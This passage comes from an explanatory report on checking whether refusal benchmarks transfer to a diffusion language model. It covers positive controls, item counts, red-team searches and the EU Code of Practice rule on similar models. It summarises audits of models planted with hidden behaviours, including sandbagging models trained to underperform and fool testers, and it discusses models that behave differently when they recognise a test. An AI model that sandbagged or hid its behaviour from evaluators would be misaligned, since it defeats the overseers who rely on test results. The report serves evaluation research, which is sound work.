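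The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it identified 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents, with confessions suppressed less strongly, but only 22.2% in models trained on demonstrations, with confessions suppressed more strongly. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a benchmark built around one training method could give false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

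Detection also depended on the type of behaviour. In ordinary chat, the agent found a model's unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from another automated auditor, the figures were 37 and 41. So a method that detects one planted behaviour nearly every time may be poor at detecting another.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on ability tests under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify which ones. It classified one of the five correctly, and then two when it was also allowed to train the models. Coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. The study used only one team of testers and five models, so it gives no usable estimate of a detection rate.

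Refusal benchmark designers have an easier job than these investigators had, because they already know what behaviour they are looking for. But a control that complies with every harmful request is also easy to detect, so the company needs some that comply only in one category of harm, or only when a request looks like ordinary work.

The check also needs more than a handful of controls. If a benchmark detects all of 10 independent controls, its true detection rate for controls of that kind could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Detecting all of 20 raises this lower limit to 86%, and raising it to 95% requires detecting all of 59. Twenty copies of one model trained on slightly different samples of the same data would not count as 20 independent controls.

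### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

Behaviour that researchers plant may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by accident during training. The main reason is that narrow finetuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examined 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may also make their own models easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely.

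The objection is weaker for a refusal benchmark, which doesn't read activations, but it still applies to behaviour. A model trained on blatant examples of compliance may comply blatantly, whereas an accidental flaw might produce partial help on a few unusual requests. The harmful answers the company used to calibrate its scorer have the same weakness, so the scorer may miss subtler ones.

Planted behaviour can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their trainers were trying to fool the testers. They add that models trained directly to underperform don't have to reason about it in writing, so testers lose a clue that a naturally deceptive model might leave. They therefore do not conclude whether real cases would be easier or harder to detect than theirs.

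One way to get more natural controls is to plant the behaviour indirectly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance and sport. Without being shown examples of the wider behaviour, they gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those fields. These rates come from eight answers to each of 168 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so each rate has a margin of error of between two and seven percentage points. That makes the rates only rough targets for an evaluator using such models as controls. Six of the 33 models in the study of readable traces were also trained indirectly, so this method may not remove the traces.

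*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes making realism part of the training goal. It checks whether a planted model shows the behaviour and whether its activations and written reasoning look natural. It also cites a finding that interpretability results from planted models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, which is another reason to use several recipes.

Controls are better for ruling an evaluation out than for proving that it works. If the benchmark misses a crude planted behaviour, it will probably miss a subtle natural one, so the company should stop relying on it. If it detects the crude behaviour, the company has learned only that the benchmark can detect at least some behaviour on this architecture.

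### Searching for new failures

The checks so far mostly cover failures the company already knows to look for, so it should also give a team time to attack the diffusion model through every input on the list, including text around the gap. The team can first test its methods on a known weakness, such as LLaDA's vulnerability to fixed text around its masks. If the team can't find that weakness, then finding none in the company's model is little evidence that none exists.

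A search result needs different treatment from a benchmark score. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time in each of six settings, independently. If the team counts a request as a failure when any setting produces a harmful answer, the rate will be

$$1 - (1-0.05)^6 \approx 26\%$$

An autoregressive model tested once per request would score 5%, although each attempt was equally risky. Truong and Koyejo warn that comparing rates counted in these two ways does not compare safety. To compare the models fairly, the company has to give both the same number of attempts and use the strongest attacks that each interface allows.

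Whether a failure defeats the claim depends on who can cause it. If a product always uses 256 masks, a failure that requires 1,024 is irrelevant, but one caused by ordinary text in a user's document is very relevant, even if no one intended an attack.

### Testing the deployed assembly

The company now repeats the main tests in the finished product, with its system prompt, filters and other models in place, using the same items it runs on the diffusion model alone. If the results differ, it reads the logs to find out whether the product changed the model's behaviour or merely lost part of the question, as Gringras's map-reduce scaffold did.

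At this stage, the company also checks for test recognition. It replays real conversations from its old product with each model, and runs the rare dangerous requests with both strong and weak signs of testing. If those signs change both models' behaviour by a similar amount, test recognition is unlikely to explain how their results compare. The old product never did gap-filling, so realistic examples of it have to come from a limited trial.

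### How many items the claim needs

A run with no harmful answers does not prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails none of 300 items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. These bounds assume that the items are independent. If the 300 items are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, there are effectively only 30 items and the bound with no failures is 9.5%. If the scorer catches only 60% of harmful answers, the bound for 300 independent items with no flags is about 1.7%. The bound applies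 only to the kind of requests the company drew its items from.

Showing that two models have the same rate takes many more items. A test that finds no significant difference is not enough, because a small test would rarely find one. The company has to choose a margin $\delta$ and show that the difference is smaller than that in both directions. If both true rates are $p$, the number of items per system is roughly

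$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2 \; 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}030$$

The first $z$ value sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring the rates equal. The second gives an 80% chance of declaring them equal when they are. So for rates near 5% and a margin of two percentage points, the company needs about 2,000 items per system. It could not show that the rates are equal with its existing 500, because even if both models scored exactly 5%, the 90% interval for the difference would extend 2.3 points in each direction, beyond the margin. Halving the margin to one point would take about 8,000 items per system.

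The company claims only that the new model is not much worse, and testing in that one direction takes about 1,500 items. Giving both models the same items can reduce this number further, because some requests are hard for any model. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, the test needs half as many items.

Adaptive testing cannot check whether test items work the same way on a new architecture as on an established one, because it assumes that they do. In this method, which Truong and Koyejo recommend, software chooses each item based on the answers so far, and they report that it takes at least 90% fewer queries. But the choice depends on estimates of each item's difficulty, which come from established models.

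Testing more items makes an estimate more precise but doesn't make it more meaningful. Before the company corrected its scorer, if both models had scored 5%, their true failure rates would have been 5.6% and almost 9%. Testing 20,000 items would still have shown equal rates, with a very narrow interval. Even if the true rates were equal, the models could fail in different ways.

An evaluation can transfer and still produce unequal rates, because a sound evaluation should give the diffusion model a worse score if that model really is less safe. An equivalence test compares the two models, so it does not test transfer directly. Matched positive controls do, because they compare how the evaluation responds to a known change in each model.

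### The EU's rule on similar models

Regulators face a similar question when they decide whether a developer can reuse some of the evidence about one model instead of gathering it again for another. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a rule for this. Its Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

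Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, defines a "safe reference model". Such a model must have reached the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must have enough visibility into its characteristics, "such as relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations". There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

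A developer may then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or immaterial differences.
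3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase.

These conditions don't require the two models to share an architecture. In this appendix, the official text mentions architecture only as something the developer must know about the reference model, although the encyclopaedia article cited earlier gives it as an example of a characteristic that should be similar. Elsewhere, the chapter requires developers to describe a model's architecture in their reports to the EU's AI Office. They must also report developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and written reasoning that people find harder to read.

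A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluators before release or for monitoring afterwards. Its developer does not have to publish a summary of its safety report, and can skip the usual six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk identified. The developer still has to assess the risks itself. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

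The table compares the rule with the five assumptions behind a transfer.

| Assumption | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The items reach new failures | No foreseeable new risk scenario, and some open-ended testing | How hard to search through inputs that only the new architecture has |
| The items function alike | Ability scores no higher than the reference's | Whether equal scores mean equal ability in both architectures |
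| The scorer reads outputs alike | A safety margin wide enough for measurement error | Whether to measure the error separately on each model |
| Behaviour under test stands for behaviour outside it | Evaluations that limit deception and are a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere | Whether the two models recognise tests equally often |
| Results hold in the assembled system | Tests that match the expected tools and scaffold | How a particular product changes each model |

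For some risks, it makes good sense for the benchmark condition to compare ability, even across architectures. A model that knows less about pathogens than the reference can give less help to someone making a weapon, whether or not it refuses. But the comparison depends on bringing out the new model's full ability. A diffusion model run with a poor sampler could score below the reference and seem to qualify. To guard against this, the Code requires developers to use the best available methods to draw out a model's abilities, including adjusting the computing power it uses when it runs.

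For risks that depend on what a model tends to do, low ability scores are much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a diffusion model scores slightly below the reference on every ability test but complies with harmful requests far more often when asked to fill a gap in existing text. It meets the benchmark condition, so only the conditions about foreseeable scenarios and known differences could disqualify it, and both depend on what the developer knows. The developer may know of no differences in a new design because hardly anyone has looked for them, whereas a familiar design may have had years of testing. Given the published work on diffusion models, a developer would now find it difficult to call this weakness unforeseeable, but the next unfamiliar architecture will start without such research.

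Under the chapter, developers also need not repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessment that are "still appropriate". They must update their report if they have reason to think their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include new tools, more computing power at run time, changes in how products use the model, and developments that undermine the external validity of its evaluations. For a diffusion model, a large increase in the number of denoising steps could count as more computing power.

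The provision is reasonable for a new version of a familiar design. For a new architecture, a careful developer would read the condition about known differences as a duty to look for differences, using checks like the company's. Regulators could make that duty explicit without rewriting the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance to clarify its concepts between reviews.

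### Accept, narrow the claim or rebuild

An evaluator can accept the evaluation for the new architecture if every assumption behind the claim has passed a check that could have exposed a serious failure. The matched controls should get similar scores, human reviewers should find that the scorer makes similar errors on both models, and the search should find no new failure that users could cause. Acceptance covers only the tested settings and product, so it no longer applies once the company changes the sampler or the scaffold.

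If the checks support only part of the claim, the evaluator can accept the evaluation for that part. A benchmark that ranks the diffusion controls correctly but underestimates how often they show the behaviour being tested can still help developers choose between versions of the model. A benchmark that works for typed requests can support a claim about a chat interface. If nobody has measured how the new model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, the claim should cover only behaviour under test conditions.

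The evaluator needs to rebuild the benchmark when it misses obvious positive controls, when the scorer cannot distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones on the new model, or when the important failures come through inputs that the benchmark's items never use. The evaluator may be able to keep the definition of harm and many of the requests, but has to validate the new test from the start.

The company reaches different conclusions about its two features. For the chat box, it expands the benchmark to 2,000 typed requests and uses the corrected scorer. The old model gives harmful answers to 5.0% of requests and the diffusion model to 4.6%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points better to 0.7 points worse for the diffusion model, which is inside the margin. The controls score alike, and neither the product's software nor signs of testing make much difference, so the company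 accepts the benchmark for typed requests at the product's settings.

For gap-filling, the diffusion model gives harmful answers to 40% of the new items with text on both sides of the gap. The old model never did this job, so the company has no earlier rate to match and must set an absolute limit. It chooses 1%, retrains the model and writes 300 independent items that it did not use in training. A single harmful answer would put the upper bound on the model's rate of harmful answers above 1%. Until the model passes, the company can release the chat box with gap-filling switched off.
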